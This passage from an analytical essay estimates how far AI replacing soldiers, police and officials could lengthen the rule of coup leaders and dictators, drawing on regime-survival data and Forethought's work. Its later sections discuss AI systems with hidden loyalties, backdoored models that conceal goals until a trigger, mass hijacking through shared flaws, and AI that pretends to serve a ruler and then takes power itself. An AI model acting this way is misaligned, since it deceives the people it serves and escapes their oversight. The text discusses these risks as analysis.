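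That estimate is hard to reconcile with the record. An 80 percent chance of lasting another 65 years or so implies a risk of about 0.3 percent a year. Coup-installed leaders dropped out of Zhu's data at about 6 percent a year between their 15th and 20th years. If 40 percent of those exits were deaths, as among long-serving personalist rulers, the risk of losing power otherwise was 3.6 percent a year, which gives a 9 percent chance of lasting 65 more years. Stalin's chance was probably higher because he had purged his circle far more thoroughly than most, but an 80 percent chance would mean his yearly risk was about a tenth that of other rulers who had lasted as long.

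Caplan's historical argument is stronger than his estimate, and it does not conflict with the survival figures. Geddes and colleagues would count no regime breakdown when Stalin or Mao died, because the Communist Party stayed in power, but life under both regimes changed a great deal. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also found that repression tended to ease in the five years after an autocrat left, most of all after a personalist ruler of 20 years or more. Some of that easing may be a return to normal, because repression usually rises towards the end of a long reign.

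## Replacing soldiers, police and officials with AI

Foreign guards, relatives, a ruling party and well-paid allies have kept Teodoro Obiang in power for 47 years, though any of them could have abandoned him. Rulers take this risk because they cannot guard a palace, read a million messages or collect taxes alone. If AI systems did that work, a ruler would need fewer people, and those who refused an order would be easier to replace.

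### The argument

Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in 2025. The paper is mainly about how a small group could seize power, but much of its reasoning also applies to someone who already has it. It argues that even dictators share power in practice, because armies, governments and economies all need large numbers of people. An AI workforce could instead be "singularly loyal", meaning that it would carry out the orders of one person or a small group. Soldiers who refused to fire, officials who resigned in protest and workers who went on strike would then lose most of their influence. The ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him to power.

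The argument depends on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as planning, public administration and weapons design, and on robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Davidson and his co-authors say this is far beyond the AI of 2025, but they cite researchers and industry leaders who think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five to ten years. Their estimates of how much work a single AI company could control by 2030 range from the equivalent of 5 million workers to 50 billion.

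Capable AI would not automatically be loyal to a ruler. Davidson and his co-authors expect pressure to make government and military systems obey the law. They still worry that leaders will push for personal control of these systems, that a war or other crisis will rush the decision, and that nobody will settle what a system should do when an order conflicts with the law. In one of their scenarios, an army buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clearly ranking the two, and the robots sometimes obey illegal orders.

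A regime installed by coup faces less pressure to limit its use of AI. A junta that has suspended the constitution and dissolved parliament has already removed the institutions most likely to object, so any limits would have to come from its own officers or from whoever supplies the AI systems.

### Watching the population and the elite

Surveillance used to need a huge workforce. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) cites an estimate that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had one spy for every 66 citizens. Most dictatorships could never recruit, train and keep the loyalty of so many agents. Now a government can buy surveillance equipment abroad and train a small group of officials to use it.

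The people who carry out a ruler's surveillance can also threaten him. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali had run Tunisia's internal security before he overthrew its president in 1987. In Sudan, the intelligence chief Salah Gosh visited Omar al-Bashir the night before his fall in 2019 and assured him that the protest camp was no threat, according to a Reuters investigation that year. Within hours, regular soldiers had replaced Bashir's palace guards.

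Steven Feldstein, who studies digital repression, argues that AI helps autocrats deal with disloyal agents, costs less than older surveillance, and works particularly well against challengers from outside the regime. That last advantage matters less to a new coup ruler, whose own colleagues are often the greater threat. Yoo and Moon (2025) point out in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* that researchers have mostly studied digital repression of the public, although insiders remove most authoritarian leaders.

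Finding a plot among insiders is hard even for a very accurate system, because plotters are rare. If an army has 1,000 officers, five of them plotting, a system that flags 90 percent of plotters and 5 percent of everyone else would flag about 54 officers, only four or five of them plotters. If the ruler dismissed them all, he would probably stop the plot, but about 50 loyal officers would have a new reason to start another. Even if the system flagged only 0.5 percent of loyal officers, it would still flag about one for every real plotter. Developers also have few examples to train such a system on, since there have been only about 500 coup attempts since 1950, in very different armies.

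Governments have nevertheless gone furthest with AI in surveillance. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a March 2026 study that found 11 African governments had together spent more than $2 billion on AI-powered surveillance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a sharp fall in the cost and labour of watching a whole population, but adds that AI extends authoritarian practices without creating them. Governments can also use digital tools to watch their own officials. Frantz and her co-authors cite research showing that Chinese censors often leave up posts about local corruption, which lets the leadership monitor local officials.

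### What digital surveillance has done so far

Frantz and colleagues scored autocracies on six practices, including censoring and monitoring social media and shutting down the internet. For 2001 to 2017, they compared each year's score with what happened the following year. The table shows the effect of raising the score by one unit, which is slightly more than a standard deviation.

| Outcome | Usual yearly chance | Change after a one-unit increase |
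|---|---|---|
| At least one protest against the government | 58% | 4 to 6 points lower |
| Regime collapse, comparing different regimes | 3.7% | about 1.3 points lower |
| Regime collapse, comparing each regime with itself at other times | 3.7% | close to zero, could be chance |

The second row could reflect other differences between the regimes, since governments that can afford extensive surveillance may be more stable anyway. The third row is a better guide to what happens when a ruler increases surveillance, and it shows no clear gain. But it is a weak test, because only 41 regimes collapsed in those years. The scores also cover simple measures such as internet shutdowns, so we can learn little from them about AI in particular.

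Tunisia's regime had the third-highest average digital repression score in the data, about 90, and it fell to mass protest in 2011. Sudan's ranked eleventh, and Bashir lost power in 2019. Digital repression may have delayed both events, but it did not stop soldiers and generals from abandoning their rulers.

According to Democracy Digest, the same three researchers make a more dramatic claim, that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 but has lasted nearly 25 years since. Digital tools probably explain only part of that increase. Coups brought down about a third of the regimes that fell before 2001 but only 9 percent of those that fell between 2001 and 2017. Many short-lived military regimes had also disappeared by then, leaving more durable ones.

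The most detailed evidence on AI itself comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news-based records of local unrest with police purchases of facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Some other local change might have caused both, so the researchers repeated the test using only the variation in unrest predicted by the weather and by unrest elsewhere in China. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

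They then tested whether the technology reduced unrest. Weather that usually encourages unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures whose police had already bought more AI, while AI bought by other public agencies made no such difference. Police forces that bought more AI also hired fewer staff afterwards and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. Their suppliers produced about 49 percent more software two years after a first contract of this kind and became three times as likely to start exporting.

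Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their records include only unrest that reached the news, so some of the apparent calm could be due to better control of reporting.

The Chinese findings suggest that AI can replace some of the people who do surveillance, but it has not replaced those who use force. Frantz and colleagues found that when autocracies increased digital repression, they also used more torture and political killing. They suggest that better information helps governments choose their targets. In Egypt, for example, the authorities arrested at least 33 opposition figures after hacking the phones of government critics.

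*When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies for Covert Repression?* (2025) finds that digital technology leads to covert repression when a state also has a history of open repression, as in Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It also identifies two routes to covert repression that involve no digital technology.

### Policing crowds

Rulers still need police and soldiers to clear a square of protesters, and regimes such as Bashir's have fallen when they refused. AI could make rulers less dependent on them by stopping crowds from forming. In 2022, police in Moscow used facial recognition cameras in the metro to detain people on their way to protests. Officers still made the arrests, but detaining people one at a time takes fewer officers than dispersing a crowd. The order is also easier to obey than an order to fire on thousands, because it weighs less on officers' consciences and there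 is no crowd for them to join.

Remotely controlled machines could also make enforcers more willing to fire. In the earlier example, a soldier with full pay refused to fire on neighbours and relatives if he thought the ruler had more than a 20 percent chance of falling. If working from a screen halved his guilt, that threshold would rise to 35 percent, close to the 40 percent at which he would refuse to fire on strangers. The real effect of distance could be smaller, since an operator may see the faces of the people he harms more clearly than a soldier in a line does.

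In 2018, Israeli forces used human-controlled drones to drop tear gas on protesters in Gaza. Replacing the police altogether would be far harder, because the machines would have to tell protesters from passers-by, hold streets for days and cope with people trying to disable them. There is no public record of a government clearing a mass protest with machines alone. Davidson and his co-authors tentatively suggest a rule that autonomous weapons may not fire on a country's own citizens and that only human soldiers may confront an uprising.

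### Fighting

A ruler also needs people who will risk death to protect him from rebels, invaders and plotters. Most of Mobutu Sese Seko's army fled or looted when rebels approached, and the Gambian army chief declined to fight for Yahya Jammeh. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove this dependence, but the machines would have to guard buildings, hold towns, move supplies and repair one another as well as shoot.

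Armies have automated much less of soldiers' work than the spread of drones suggests. Small drones cause a large share of the casualties in Ukraine. Most have human pilots, although software can now steer some during the last part of the flight. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade reported attacking Russian positions near Kharkiv using only flying and ground robots, which soldiers directed remotely. Forethought notes that military AI systems are designed to follow instructions, while human operators remain responsible for whether those instructions are legal.

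The juntas in Mali and Burkina Faso have bought Turkish armed drones, which each need only a small crew and let a ruler attack distant rebels without relying on a large, poorly paid infantry. But the drones did not stop insurgents from blocking fuel deliveries to Mali's capital in late 2025, because protecting a road requires people stationed along it.

Poor countries, where coups are more common, also have less financial reason to replace soldiers. Forethought's report cites a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour to run in 2025, and that this could fall below $1 with mass production. Guarding a post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five soldiers working 1,800 hours each. Five soldiers earning $200 a month each would cost $12,000 a year. One robot would cost about $158,000 at the 2025 price and $8,800 at $1 an hour. A ruler who feared his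 guards might pay far more than $12,000 for a loyal replacement, but at first he could afford this only at the most sensitive posts.

### Running the administration and the economy

Officials and workers have occasionally stopped a coup without fighting. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin with the help of rebellious troops. Senior civil servants would not carry out his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up after four days, too soon for his coup to count as successful under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule. Civil servants and railway workers in Myanmar also went on strike against the 2021 coup, but the army stayed in power.

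Much of an official's work, such as assessing taxes, checking claims and issuing permits, is reading documents and applying rules, which is much closer to what AI can already do than guarding a road is. Davidson and his co-authors warn that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff, and that cheap AI labour could let a leader enforce the law selectively against his opponents. He could also replace officials in institutions meant to check him, such as an electoral commission.

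Governments have mostly used AI to assist officials. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement and promised that it would end corruption, but elected politicians remained in charge of the government. Even a government that fully automated its tax office would still need people to do manual work in power stations, hospitals and ports.

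Forethought also compares AI revenue to oil revenue. A government that can fund itself by taxing AI companies would depend less on its citizens and so have less reason to keep them prosperous. This applies best to countries where those companies are based. A junta in the Sahel would more likely pay a foreign company for AI than tax one, and a junta that funds itself from gold or oil already has the independence that AI revenue would bring.

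According to *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because it will leave many citizens redundant and disaffected. Unemployed people have more reason and more time to protest. But people whose work the economy no longer needs cannot pressure a ruler by striking, and this loss of power could outweigh their extra anger.

### Dependence on suppliers and engineers

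A ruler who replaced his soldiers with machines would still need people to build, supply and repair them. These people could refuse even if the state's own employees did not, as foreign companies did in two cases. Sudan's intelligence service under Bashir bought spyware from an Italian company, Hacking Team, which suspended the service in November 2014 while United Nations investigators were asking about the sale. In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the *Guardian* reported that the military was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

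Suppliers would still be a weaker check on a ruler than an army. A few hundred engineers are easier to pay, watch and replace than 20,000 soldiers, and a foreign supplier's staff are unlikely to have relatives among the protesters. A ruler can also choose suppliers whose governments do not object to what he does. Frantz and colleagues note that Huawei, a Chinese company, had installed surveillance technology in more than a dozen authoritarian countries. For some tasks he could use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's continued help, though he would still need chips, electricity and technicians.

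A ruler's dependence on a foreign AI supplier resembles Obiang's dependence on his Moroccan guards, since the supplier is unlikely to want the presidency. But the supplier could still help a rival take power, or threaten to switch off the ruler's defences during a dispute. That would give the supplier's government a more direct hold over him than aid donors had over earlier juntas, because cutting aid weakens a ruler over months, while switching off his guards could leave him exposed within a day.

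### Systems that turn against the ruler

The supplier could also build in a hidden loyalty. Davidson and his co-authors describe AI systems that would appear to serve an army while working for someone else, perhaps an executive of the company that made them. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until a certain condition is met. Davidson and his co-authors call this kind of deception basic and easy to discover for now, and think it would be very difficult to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing. But detection depends on auditors with skill and access, and a coup ruler who bought his systems abroad would probably lack both the skill and the access.

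Intruders could take over an AI system even if it had no hidden loyalty. Davidson and his co-authors warn that military systems designed by the same AI may share the same flaws, so one discovered flaw could affect most of them. Human guards rarely change sides all at once, because plotters must approach them one by one and risk exposure each time. Thousands of copies of one program could switch together, without the hesitation that gives a ruler time to react.

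One defence is to buy AI systems from competing suppliers, much as earlier rulers kept rival armed units. Suppose a government uses two suppliers, and plotters have a 2 percent chance each year of taking over each one's systems. If the suppliers' weaknesses were unrelated, the chance of taking over both in the same year would be 0.04 percent. The benefit would shrink if both suppliers had used the same AI to design their products, which is why Forethought recommends using several independent developers at every stage. Rival AI forces could also fight each other, as the army and the Rapid Support Forces did in Sudan.

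A plotter might be able to take over an automated force by deceiving it, without hacking into it. Davidson and his co-authors expect AI systems to be easier to fool than people because they will have less information about their circumstances. An aide who could issue convincing orders in the ruler's name, or persuade the system that the ruler had resigned, would control everything the ruler controlled. A successful plot against an army requires many officers to believe that others will join, but a plot against an automated force might require only one person with the right access.

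### False information and lost trust

Rulers also need to know what people think, and fear makes people hide it. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, writes that rulers need credible information about the elite's intentions to handle threats from the elite, and information about the public's grievances to handle threats from below. An AI system that relied on reports from officials would repeat their omissions and lies. If it were trained on censored news and social media, it might treat people's silence as support.

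Records of what people do are harder to fake than statements of loyalty. A ruler might learn of discontent from a fall in tax payments or a run on the banks even if every official assured him that all was well. Such data are better for detecting mass discontent than small conspiracies, whose members can avoid phones and meet as part of their ordinary duties. Gosh, Bashir's intelligence chief, could probably have deceived him in an automated state too, unless Bashir had trusted the system over Gosh.

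*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), argues that tools of control may create the discontent they are meant to suppress. Many autocracies also depend on people's trust in the ruling party or its ideology, which misinformation may damage. The Chinese evidence suggests the opposite, since unrest grew less in places with more police AI, but it covers short periods and would not show resentment that builds over decades.

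### Systems that exceed their orders

Current AI does not always do what its developers tell it. Davidson and his co-authors note that developers still find it hard to make systems follow their rules when someone is trying to get around them, and recommend more cautious use if testing shows that the problem persists. A ruler might find an unreliable security system more dangerous than a disobedient soldier, because it could go beyond its orders and arrest a loyal general or fire on a crowd the ruler meant to leave alone.

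*Algorithmic A-Legality* predicts that autonomous systems will develop in ways that no regime can align with its values or punish. The failures of current systems only weakly support this prediction, because developers may solve the problem. Progress in making AI obey would help a dictator as much as anyone else.

A ruler in trouble may also be unwilling to wait for a more reliable system, because human guards are unreliable too. In 2023, Niger's presidential guard overthrew the president. If a ruler thought his officers had a 20 percent chance of overthrowing him within a year, he might accept a system with a 5 percent chance of disastrous error. Davidson and his co-authors consider a worse outcome, in which a leader uses AI that only pretends to share his aims. He might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself.

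Suppliers may also train their systems to refuse some orders. Forethought recommends that developers train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. A company, possibly in another country, would then decide which orders the AI refuses, a decision soldiers once made for themselves. But a regime that makes its own laws can legalize many abuses, and a ruler could look for a supplier with looser rules.

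### People who can still refuse

Automation would probably be partial for a long time, so many people could still refuse orders. Even so, a few machines could have a large effect. In the earlier example of ten companies guarding a capital, each company refused to fire once it had seen all those before it refuse, so all ten refused. Suppose the ruler replaces the second company with machines. The first still refuses, but the third needs to see two refusals and sees only one, so it obeys, and so do all the companies after it.

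The ruler would not know which company to replace, but replacing one at random, only a tenth of his force, would cut the average number of refusals from ten to 4.5. Soldiers who saw machines holding the square might also think the ruler was more likely to survive, which would make them more willing to obey.

The effect of replacing soldiers with AI depends on how finely balanced the army is. If two companies were willing to refuse at each stage, a ruler could replace any one company and the other nine would still refuse. A ruler whose whole army hated him would gain little from replacing a tenth of it with AI.

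The ruler would also have to get through the period when he was replacing his officers but still needed them. Machines would threaten officers' careers more directly than a presidential guard does, and those who expected to be replaced would have reason to act against him while they still commanded troops. He could avoid alarming them by starting with equipment they wanted, such as drones for use against rebels, but the officers would then control the drones.

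## Which causes of loss AI could remove, and how much time that would add

AI would help a coup ruler most against dangers from the people who work for him. It would help less against a stronger foreign army and could not by itself keep him alive. The table groups the main causes of loss by who must act, or refuse to act, for each to happen. It assumes that the AI systems obey the ruler, although unreliable software, hidden loyalties or a foreign supplier could prevent that.

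| Cause | Who must act or refuse | What automation would weaken | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-coup | Officers who move against the ruler, and units that stand aside | Most of it, once machines guard the capital | Plots by whoever controls the machines |
| Split among the officers | Officers who would rather give up power than see the army fight itself | Part of it, since fewer officers would matter | Quarrels among the few who still share power |
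| Economic slump | Unpaid enforcers and allies, plotters, protesters | Part of it, since machines need no wages | Bills for electricity, parts and software |
| Mass protest | Crowds, and soldiers who refuse to fire on them | Most of it, if machines could clear and hold streets | Armed revolt, and strikes by workers whom machines cannot replace |
| Foreign pressure | Donors, lenders and trading partners | Little | Sanctions, including on AI itself |
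| Invasion | A foreign army, and defenders who give up | Little, except that machines would not desert | Defeat by a stronger army |
| Death | Nobody | Nothing for the ruler, though it could help his regime survive him | The choice of a successor |

Protests often succeed because people inside the regime refuse to suppress them. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's Communist ruler, called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another city, and the crowd of roughly 100,000 turned against him. He ordered the security forces to disperse it. Svolik recounts that the army refused to go on using force once protests had spread across the country, and within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest. Machines able to disperse the protesters would have removed his need for the army's cooperation, but not the anger that years of shortages had caused.

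Automation could make a split among the officers less or more dangerous to a regime. If machines did most of the fighting, officers would have fewer army careers to go back to and less reason to give up power for the army's sake. But officers who saw this coming might end the regime while they still commanded the troops.

### How common each cause has been

Svolik classified how 303 dictators lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The last column of the table divides his count for each cause by the 4,587 country-years of dictatorship in the dataset by Geddes and colleagues. The two datasets cover slightly different countries and years, so the yearly chances are rough.

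| How the ruler fell | Rulers | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 4.5% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 0.7% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 0.7% |
| Assassination | 20 | 0.4% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 0.3% |
| All of these | 303 | 6.6% |

Dictatorships lost rulers by unconstitutional means at a rate of 6.6 percent a year, or about once every 15 years each. Without removals by insiders, the rate would have been 2.1 percent, or about once every 47 years. Removal by insiders, the most common cause, is also one that automation could greatly reduce. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that almost half of all leadership changes in dictatorships in this period, including lawful ones, involved the military.

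These figures cover rulers of all kinds, including party leaders and monarchs, and leave out natural deaths and lawful handovers. Many removals by insiders changed the ruler without ending the regime, so AI could extend a ruler's time in power far more than his regime's.

### The conditions for a regime that never falls

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) also sorted the reasons governments have failed to last and asked which would disappear with artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, but they say much less about how likely anyone is to build them.

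Finnveden and colleagues divide internal rebellions into two kinds. In the first, essential supporters such as the army or security forces rebel or let others do so. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this kind would end if AI systems that shared the regime's goals took over every critical function. In the second, rebels could win even if the regime's essential supporters stayed loyal. Automation alone would not stop these rebels, but they would have no realistic chance against a regime far stronger than its population.

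Foreign intervention is harder to remove. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquerors and their local allies destroyed it. Outsiders can also weaken a regime without attacking it. According to Caplan, Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Finnveden and colleagues think these outside influences would disappear only if the world were highly unified, for instance under a world government.

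Finnveden and colleagues add a cause that studies of coups seldom mention, which is change in technology or society that favours new values. The printing press, for example, helped Protestantism spread. Such changes usually work too slowly to explain why a junta falls within five years, but a regime would have to survive them to last a century. Finnveden and colleagues expect them to stop mattering once a dominant group has unlimited loyal AI, because no new invention would then help a weak faction enough to win.

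They cite Sandberg's estimate that ending ageing would give dictators only about four more years on average. They add that AI systems would not age, and that keeping copies of them in many places would protect them from accidents and assassins.

A junta could meet some of these conditions but not all. It might buy enough machines to replace its guards, and perhaps enough to overpower an unarmed population, but it could not unify the world. The claim about millions of years applies to an institution that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up. A small state with an automated army would still be vulnerable to neighbours with better machines.

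80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, takes a similar view of regimes that might last for millennia. It says war, resistance and the death of dictators ended past totalitarian regimes, and argues that advanced AI could counteract all three. For instance, an AI system could keep pursuing a dictator's goals after his death. But it roughly estimates the chance of such a long-lasting regime arising in about the next century at below 1 percent, partly because the rest of the world would resist.

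That estimate has little bearing on whether a regime that would have lasted eight years could last 30. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution would not need to start out perfectly stable. A dominant group could first invest enough to expect to survive a few decades, then use that time to extend its expected survival further. A coup ruler with more modest aims could do the same, even if the regime never became close to permanent.

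### Adding up the yearly risks

If every fall has one main cause, the yearly chance that a regime falls is the sum of the chances from each cause. Removing some of them reduces the total and lengthens the average duration:

- total hazard = hazard from coups + hazard from negotiated exits + hazard from uprisings + …
- mean duration = 1 / (total hazard × (1 − share of the hazard removed))

The table starts from the rate at which military regimes have fallen, 13 percent a year. The shares of that risk that AI could remove are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

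| Share of the hazard removed | Yearly hazard | Mean duration | Half of regimes fall within | Still in power after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 7.7 years | 5 years | 0.1% |
| One third | 8.7% | 12 years | 8 years | 1% |
| Two thirds | 4.3% | 23 years | 16 years | 11% |
| Nine tenths | 1.3% | 77 years | 53 years | 52% |

Removing the first two thirds of the risk adds about 15 years to the average time in power, and removing the next quarter or so adds another 54. Long survival therefore depends mostly on the causes that AI does not remove. A single remaining cause with a risk of 1 percent a year would limit the average to 100 years, even if AI removed all the others. At the rate in Svolik's counts, foreign intervention alone would limit it to just under 300 years.

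The subtraction slightly overstates the gain, because a regime that escapes a coup in January can still fall to an uprising in December. Using the wrong share of losses would cause a larger error. Geddes, Frantz and Wright found that force ended only 43 percent of the military regimes that collapsed, well below the roughly two thirds of removals that insiders carried out in Svolik's data. If AI prevented every forced ending and changed nothing else, the annual hazard would fall from 13 to 7.4 percent and the mean duration would rise to 13.5 years. Reaching 23 years, the mean if two thirds of the hazard disappeared, would also require officers to stop negotiating their way out.

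Personalist regimes could gain more. Force ended more than 80 percent of those that fell, so preventing every forced ending would remove at least four fifths of their hazard. Their starting hazard is also lower. The median of eight years for military and personalist regimes together implies a hazard of about 8.3 percent a year, and removing four fifths of that would give a mean duration of about 60 years. But some of the force came from foreign armies and rebels, and loyal guards would not necessarily defeat them.

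No ruler could last the 77 years in the table's final row without a change in human ageing, since a general who seized power at 45 would be 122 by then. A regime could last that long on average only by passing from one ruler to another, and choosing each successor would bring back some of the risk that AI had removed.

Sandberg's four years would also increase if other dangers decreased. Suppose a ruler has a 2 percent chance of dying naturally each year, an invented figure that ignores how the risk rises with age. If he also has a 13 percent annual chance of losing power in other ways, he lasts 6.7 years on average, and abolishing natural death would add one year. If that chance is 1.3 percent, he lasts 30 years, and abolishing natural death would add 47. Longer lives would therefore add little to dictators' time in power unless their colleagues also became unable to overthrow them.

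A ruler might use AI first to prevent the kinds of exit that lead to prison or death, and accept a larger chance of losing an election, rather than minimize his total risk of losing power. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) argues that how a leader loses office, whether through ill health, by regular means or by irregular means such as a coup, significantly affects what happens to him afterwards.

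### When one cause acts through another

The sum treats each cause as separate, but many regimes fall to several at once. When an economic slump leads to a coup, adding the time gained from preventing each one counts the same gain twice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regime has a 13 percent risk of losing power each year, that coups account for 6 points of that risk, and that slumps set off half of those coups. Protecting the ruler against both coups and slumps would lower the risk to 7 percent, and the regime would last about 14 years on average. Listing slumps as a separate 3 points would subtract them twice, giving a risk of 4 percent and an average of 25 years.

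Connections between causes can also help the ruler. If a protest succeeds only when soldiers refuse to fire, replacing the soldiers would prevent the ruler's fall, even though a researcher would have recorded that fall as an uprising. An economic slump would also be less dangerous if nobody could turn the discontent into a coup.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that rulers liberalise their institutions when the threat from the masses grows, and tighten control to reduce threats from the elite. A ruler whose machines could control any crowd would have less reason to liberalise. He might then avoid the concessions through which some dictators have lost power peacefully, such as the 30 in Svolik's data who stepped down under pressure to democratise.

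People whom the ruler blocks from one route to power may, however, take another, as excluded ethnic groups in Africa did when they turned from coups to civil war. Officers who could not reach the palace might likewise join an insurgency, attack the supply of electricity to the machines or look for help abroad. If a share *r* of the falls that AI prevents happen anyway by another route, the calculation becomes:

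- hazard that remains = starting hazard × (1 − share removed × (1 − *r*))

If automation removed nine tenths of a 13 percent annual risk of losing power, but a quarter of the blocked falls happened through other causes, the remaining risk would be 4.2 percent a year. Regimes would then last 24 years on average, compared with 77 if none of the blocked falls happened. Even a modest amount of substitution between causes would therefore cancel most of the benefit of very effective automation.

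Some rulers have escaped the danger from their allies without AI, and their fates give a partial test of what removing that danger would do. Svolik observes that dictators who have concentrated power in their own hands usually fall in ways unrelated to their inner circle. Saddam Hussein lost power to a foreign army, Muammar Gaddafi to an uprising and Joseph Stalin to a stroke. A ruler safe from coups can only leave by some other route, so these cases don't show that blocking coups led to other threats. All three ruled for more than 20 years, so any such effect was slow.

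Automation could also make the remaining dangers more frequent. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would do mental work much faster than people, which would speed up technological progress and the social processes that lead to wars and shifts of power. If such events became five times as frequent, a remaining hazard of 1.3 percent a year would become 6.5 percent, and the mean duration would fall from 77 to about 15 years. They treat this faster pace as a reason for rulers to seek stability, since a person might otherwise live through several eras' worth of turmoil. A small junta would probably find that much stability difficult to achieve.

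### The years before the machines arrive

The table of removed shares assumes that a regime has its machines from the first day. A new ruler would more likely spend years installing them, and while he did, he would still depend on officers who could see what he was doing. Regimes are also usually most fragile when they are young, as Djuve and colleagues note.

Suppose that a junta needs five years to automate its guards, police and army, and that its yearly risk of losing power then drops from 13 to 1.3 percent. Half of such juntas would still fall within the first five years, so the median junta would last no longer than before. The other half would last 77 more years on average, which would raise the average for the whole group to 42 years.

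If the officers resisted and the juntas' annual risk of losing power were 20 percent for the first five years, only a third would reach automation. Juntas would still last 29 years on average, almost four times the present figure, but half would fall within a little over three years. A minority that lasted very long would raise the average, but most new rulers would be in more danger than they are now and could not expect to keep power.

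A ruler could shorten the dangerous period by automating the defence of only the places a coup has to capture, such as the palace, the main barracks in the capital and the broadcasting centre. That would cost less and alarm fewer officers than replacing the whole army. He would still depend on soldiers in the provinces, where rebels might gain ground, but rebels usually take longer to threaten a capital than its own garrison would. He might also gain enough time to continue automating, which fits the argument that stability can grow in stages.

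The order in which the technology arrives also matters. Rulers can already buy software that monitors officers, but not robots that can control a street. A ruler who used surveillance to purge officers before he could replace them might provoke the coup he feared. If he waited until the machines could fight, the officers would have longer to act but less evidence that he planned to replace them.

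### Whether the record applies to a rich state

The 13 percent figure is based largely on poor countries in an unusual period. Geddes and colleagues report that military regimes were most common at the height of the Cold War and became rarer from the 1980s, while personalist regimes increased steadily. Few researchers would expect a junta today to face the same officers, patrons and rivals as one in the 1960s.

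The general risk to regimes has also risen and fallen over time. Djuve and colleagues identified two turbulent periods, from 1798 to 1881 and from 1913 to 1995, each followed by a calmer one. About 20 percent of regimes broke down in 1848, compared with 1 to 5 percent a year between 1880 and the First World War. These rates are not directly comparable with the 13 percent, because Djuve and colleagues include democracies and divide regimes more finely than Geddes and colleagues do. But they show that the starting hazard can change greatly for reasons unrelated to automation.

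Wealth probably lowers the yearly risk of breakdown. In the post-war data, the estimate by Djuve and colleagues implies that a country with ten times another's income per head has about half the yearly odds of a breakdown. For a junta, that would cut the yearly risk from 13 to about 7 percent. Removing nine tenths of the remaining risk would then give a mean duration of about 150 years, compared with 77 without the effect of wealth. This is a large extrapolation, because very few rich countries have had a junta. The link was also weaker, and could have been chance, when Djuve and colleagues compared each country only with itself over the whole period since 1789.

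Other features of a rich state work against a coup ruler. Its economy depends on contracts, foreign trade and specialised workers, and this dependence has tended to force juntas out. Its citizens may also expect to choose their government, so a coup ruler would begin with more opponents than an officer who had replaced another officer as ruler. AI could reduce his need for workers, but until it did, a strike could stop far more of the economy than in a country where most people farm.

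Yet the foreign dangers in the table would be much weaker for a ruler who controlled a rich and powerful state. He would not depend on aid that donors could cut off, and no foreign army has ever overthrown the government of a nuclear-armed country. If the leading AI companies were inside his borders, he could tax them, take them over or order them to serve him, so he would be less exposed to a supplier's refusal than a junta that imported its systems. He would still need the cooperation of staff at those companies and at the agencies that ran the machines. No past coup ruler has depended mainly on such people, so there is no record to show how often they would refuse.
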